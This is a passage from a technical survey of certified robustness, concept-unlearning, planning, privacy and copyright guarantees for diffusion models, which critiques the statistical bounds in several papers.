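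The equality would almost never hold exactly, so ProTIP uses a statistical test. It generates images from the original and misspelled prompts, computes their CLIP scores against the original prompt, and counts the misspelling as harmful only if its images score significantly lower. A misspelling that turned every brown dog black would not count as harmful if the prompt didn't mention the colour.

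To save computation, the test checks the scores up to five times, starting at about 12 pictures per prompt and ending at about 59. It stops early if the scores are clearly lower or if a significant difference has become unlikely. Of 400 misspellings of one prompt, 347 passed, including 246 at the first check.

ProTIP's test is designed to have a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless misspelling and a 30 per cent chance of missing one that lowers the scores by half a standard deviation. Because ProTIP counts the missed ones as harmless, its estimate can exceed the true robustness. If half of all misspellings did exactly that much damage and the rest did none, about 62 per cent would pass on average, although only 50 per cent would be harmless.

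ProTIP keeps drawing misspellings until it can prove a target, such as a robustness of 0.8. An ordinary confidence bound would be invalid here, because the test could stop at a lucky moment. Zhang and colleagues use a version of Hoeffding's inequality that stays valid whenever the test stops. With $n$ misspellings and an error probability $\alpha$, its margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

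They report that one prompt reached the target after 70 to 100 misspellings, but this formula can't give that result. At $n=100$ the margin is above 0.2 at every confidence level, so the guaranteed robustness would be below 0.8 even if all 100 misspellings passed. At 95 per cent confidence, reaching the target takes at least 146 misspellings. The derivations in the appendix appear to use base-10 logarithms where the theorem needs natural ones, which would explain the early stops. The stated confidence levels are therefore probably too high.

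Zhang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, on captions from COCO. With a tenth of the words misspelt, an average of at least 103 out of 400 misspellings per prompt were harmful for v1.5, 108 for v1.4 and 112 for SDXL-Turbo, across 36 prompts. Running a spelling checker on the prompt first made the models more robust.

But an attacker can choose which letters to change instead of changing them at random. If one in a million of the 20 trillion possible five-letter changes to a 50-letter prompt were harmful, the robustness would be 0.999999, and a test of a few hundred variants would almost certainly find none of them. The attacker would still have 20 million harmful prompts to choose from.

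### Removed concepts

Developers sometimes edit a model's weights to stop it from producing nudity, a painter's style or a celebrity's face. They usually test the edit by attacking it, and the result depends heavily on how long the attack runs. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) attacked a version of SD-Turbo, a fast image generator, that had been edited with a method called UCE to remove sexual content. The attacks' success rate was zero with a budget of 100 queries and 65 per cent with 10,000.

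One weaker guarantee is an upper bound, at 99 per cent confidence, on the chance that a removed concept reappears when the prompt's encoding moves at random within a neighbourhood. The method shifts the encodings of prompts related to the concept in a direction associated with it. One classifier checks that each shifted encoding still carries the concept, and another detects whether the concept appears in the generated images.

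The bound adds up the possible sources of failure. For violence in an unedited SDXL-Turbo, these are 0.268 for encodings that lost the concept, 0.158 for pictures that showed it, 0.134 and 0.137 for the two classifiers' errors, and 0.040 for sampling error. The total is 0.737, although the second classifier found violence in only 16 per cent of the pictures.

The probability in Mansi and colleagues' theorem is an average over a chosen distribution of encodings, although they describe the bound as holding uniformly over the neighbourhood. An attacker can look for the worst encoding. They tested six editing methods on two models and three kinds of concept, and in 4 of the 36 cases, the success rate of an attack exceeded the bound. For artistic styles that a method called MACE had removed from SD-Turbo, the best attack worked 50 per cent of the time, while the bound was 43 per cent. This doesn't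 contradict the theorem, because the attacks used other prompts, but it means the bound doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve.

The 99 per cent confidence also assumes independent samples, but the 12,270 pictures for each concept come from only 600 prompts. If pictures from the same prompt always agreed, the sampling margin for the pictures would have to be 0.068 instead of 0.015.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a different kind of proof. Its method minimises the mutual information between the concept and the generated pictures, a measure of how much you can learn about one from the other. Mutual information is also an average, so rare prompts could still bring the concept back even when the value is low.

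As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a certificate for a full-size text-to-image model that covers every change of prompt within a stated limit. One obstacle, according to Seferis and colleagues, is that text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise. They leave choosing a suitable distribution of noisy prompts as an open problem.

### Planners that always obey a rule

Worst-case guarantees exist for very small diffusion models. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) work with generators that turn random noise into a route for a vehicle or drone. The user writes a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. For example, a rule might require a car to always stay on the road and eventually turn left.

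The method first searches for a starting noise whose route satisfies the rule with some margin. It places a small box around that noise and uses bound propagation to prove that every starting noise in the box gives a valid route. Then it enlarges the box until the proof fails or the box meets another one. The new generator keeps the network's weights but samples its starting noise only from the certified boxes, so its routes satisfy the rule with probability 1.

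The table gives the percentage of routes that obeyed the rule without a certificate. "Guided" means the generator searched for a good starting noise for each route but did not prove that the route would obey the rule.

| Task | GAN, original | GAN, guided | Diffusion, original | Diffusion, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 8 | 100 | 26 | 87 |
| Left turn at a crossroads | 27 | 72 | 36 | 100 |
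| Route around obstacles | 11 | 96 | 9 | 56 |
| Drone in a city | 47 | 99 | not feasible | not feasible |

The figure was 100 per cent with certified boxes in every case that Giacomarra and colleagues could run. The GAN and diffusion results aren't directly comparable because the diffusion models planned shorter routes under easier rules.

The diffusion models took only six denoising steps and produced at most 17 points on a flat map, or 34 numbers. Even so, one verification pass took about 120 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for a GAN, and enlarging a box takes several passes. Plain interval bounds were too loose, so the researchers used a tighter method that tracks linear relations between units. The drone task needed a third coordinate and more denoising steps, which made verification infeasible. Once the boxes exist, though, generating 200 valid routes takes two seconds, while the guided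 search takes an hour.

The boxes cover very little of the original noise. Each one starts with a half-width of 0.01, and in 34 dimensions a sample from the original Gaussian has less than a 1 in $10^{71}$ chance of falling inside it. Even for a box ten times as wide, the chance would be less than 1 in $10^{37}$. Each certificate also holds for only one starting position of the vehicle. Still, the certificates show that bound propagation can get through several denoising steps if the model is small enough.

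### Checking a robot's next move

Diffusion policies control robots by denoising random noise into a short sequence of actions. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) certifies the chosen actions rather than the network. Its method, CAST, draws eight sequences from the policy, predicts where each would take the robot, and discards those that come too close to an obstacle. A second network then picks the most promising of the rest.

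The safety theorem makes no assumptions about the policy or the second network. Every certified sequence is safe as long as the errors in predicting the robot and the obstacle stay within the margins that the check allows for. The policy only has to propose a safe sequence. If a share $\beta$ of its proposals passes the check, a batch of eight contains at least one that passes with probability $1-(1-\beta)^8$, which is 83 per cent for $\beta=0.2$. If none passes, CAST corrects an unsafe proposal, but the corrected version may not pass either.

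In a simulated task with a robot arm and a can, CAST completed the task without breaking the constraint in 89 per cent of runs with a moving obstacle, compared with 61 per cent for a standard safety filter. With a limit on effort, CAST did so in 70 per cent of runs and the filter in 37 per cent. Moroncelli and Roveda report violations in at most 0.5 per cent of CAST's runs.

An image service could do the same by generating several pictures and showing one that passes a check. But a simple formula gives a robot's distance from an obstacle, while checking a picture for nudity takes another classifier, which an attacker may be able to fool.

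Certifying the policy itself is much harder. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) computes a tube around a racing drone's path that should contain its actual flight. The rigorous tube is too wide to fit through any of the gates, and only one based on measured behaviour is narrow enough. The certificate also fails for a policy that uses camera images, which the paper attributes to bounding the score network by norms, much as Lipschitz methods do. Lauzier, Girard and Ferland (2025), in *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies*, study a robot that starts moving before the denoising has finished. They relate its stability to the variance of the demonstrations it learned from, but this stability is different from resistance to attacks.

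### Guidance with a perfect score

In *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026) prove something close to a worst-case guarantee, but only for a model that knows the true score. They assume that the images for each label fill a convex region and that the regions for different labels don't overlap. Under these assumptions, the guided deterministic sampler ends in the requested label's region from every starting noise and at every guidance strength of at least 1. The stochastic sampler does so with probability 1.

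The reason lies in the model's best guess at the clean picture. For the requested label, the guess is an average of pictures in that label's region, so in a convex region it must lie inside. The sampler moves towards this guess, while guidance also pushes it away from the guesses for other labels. Near the end of the run, the pull wins. In the deterministic case, as long as the distance $D$ to the region isn't already close to zero, it shrinks at least as fast as

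$$\frac{dD}{dt}\le-\frac{D}{4\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the remaining noise level. The pull grows without limit as the noise disappears. The result also holds for finite steps if they are small enough, and stronger guidance may require smaller ones.

The argument fails for a learned score. Cao and colleagues note that the result would still hold if the errors had a small enough bound everywhere, which training doesn't provide. Guidance makes this worse because it steers the sampler away from the noised images used in training. The network may then make large errors on the inputs the sampler visits, and nobody has shown how to extend the theorem to this case.

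Convexity is a strong assumption for photographs because it requires the pixel-by-pixel average of two cat pictures to be a plausible cat picture. In two-dimensional simulations, the samplers also reached some regions that weren't convex. Even in the ideal case, a change in the starting noise could turn one cat into a completely different one.

### How much one training picture can matter

Differential privacy limits the effect of a single training record. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

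$$\Pr[M(\mathcal D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(\mathcal D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Differential privacy gives a worst-case guarantee, because it covers every training set and every record. But it concerns only the training data, so it doesn't limit how much a changed prompt can alter the output. The guarantee also weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. Ignoring $\delta$, one training image can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7 when $\varepsilon=1$, but by up to about 22,000 when $\varepsilon=10$. At $\varepsilon=10$, the probability of a result could therefore rise from one in 100,000 to 22 per cent.

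The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits each picture's influence on every update and then adds Gaussian noise to the update. It works for any network because the noise is added during training, so nobody has to bound what the network computes. After training, the owner can generate any number of pictures without weakening the guarantee.

*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, 2026) collects the FID scores of earlier methods. At $\varepsilon=10$ on CIFAR-10, DP-DM, which trains only on the private pictures, has an FID of 97.7, while DP-LDM, which starts from a model trained on public pictures, reaches 8.4. The non-private DDPM of Ho and colleagues reached 3.17. On small pictures of celebrity faces, DP-DM scores 78.3 and DP-LDM scores 14.3. Much of the loss in image quality from private training therefore depends on whether there are similar public pictures to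 start from.

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) compares private and ordinary training on three million bedroom pictures. The ordinary model had an FID of 26.5. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the private model produced only pictures with severely distorted colours. Training with a weaker form of privacy, which treats blurred copies of the pictures as public, gave sharp images and an FID of about 42.

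Private training can be applied to large diffusion models. *DP-SAPF* (2026) privately fine-tunes full-size versions of Stable Diffusion, and the guarantee covers the pictures used for fine-tuning but not the public ones from the original training. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), which uses no public pictures, compares diffusion models with only 3.8 million parameters.

Cheng and colleagues try to get privacy from the sampler instead. Each step of a stochastic sampler already adds Gaussian noise, which can hide the influence of one training picture. The effects of the steps combine as the root of a sum of squares, just as for a changed prompt. However, nobody knows how to bound a trained network's response to one training picture. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the network with a weighted average of the training pictures for the early steps, and use a network trained on public pictures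 for the remaining steps.

The paper's certified $\varepsilon$ is about 11 for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an FID of 27.1. It is unclear how much the private images contribute to that score. Under the published formula, each one typically has a weight below $10^{-300}$ in the average, so nearly everything in the output would come from the public network. But the paper's figures show images taking shape during the private steps, so the code may use different weights. If it does, the guarantee would need to be recalculated.

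### Copies of protected works

Near access-freeness is a guarantee against copying. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model $p$ with a model $\mathrm{safe}_C$ whose training data left out the protected work $C$. In its strictest form, the definition requires that for every protected work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$ that $p$ can produce,

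$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)}\le k.$$

The model is then at most $2^k$ times as likely to copy $C$ as the safe model, which was trained without $C$. If the safe model would produce a close copy by accident with probability $2^{-1000}$ and $k=100$, the protected model does so with probability at most $2^{-900}$. Unlike differential privacy, the definition restricts only the outputs, so the weights could contain a perfect copy of $C$.

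One way to meet the definition is to split the training set in half and train a model on each half. If each protected work appears in only one half, one of the two models was trained without it. The final model gives each picture the smaller of its probabilities under the two models, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose each model reproduces a different memorised picture half of the time, and the two models have the same output distribution the rest of the time. Each memorised picture has probability zero under the other model, so the final model never produces either.

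In general, this construction achieves $k\le-\log_2(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. The guarantee can be useful even when the models hardly overlap, since a distance of $1-2^{-100}$ still gives $k=100$.

A more practical version generates pictures with an ordinary model and rejects any to which that model gives more than $2^k$ times the probability that either half-model gives. Vyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, treating two heavily duplicated pictures as protected works. The ordinary model clearly reproduced both. If the filter accepts a share $\nu$ of the pictures, it changes the distribution by at most $1-\nu$ in total variation, so FID should worsen only slightly as long as the filter rejects few pictures. Rejections also weaken the guarantee, from $k$ to $k+\log_2(1/\nu)$. Vyas and colleagues report no significant loss of quality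 in their experiments. A greater drawback is the need to train the extra models and compute each picture's probability, which a diffusion model doesn't supply directly.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. The definition protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but its guarantee does not extend across many prompts. A user could therefore recover a little of a protected work from each answer and combine the pieces.
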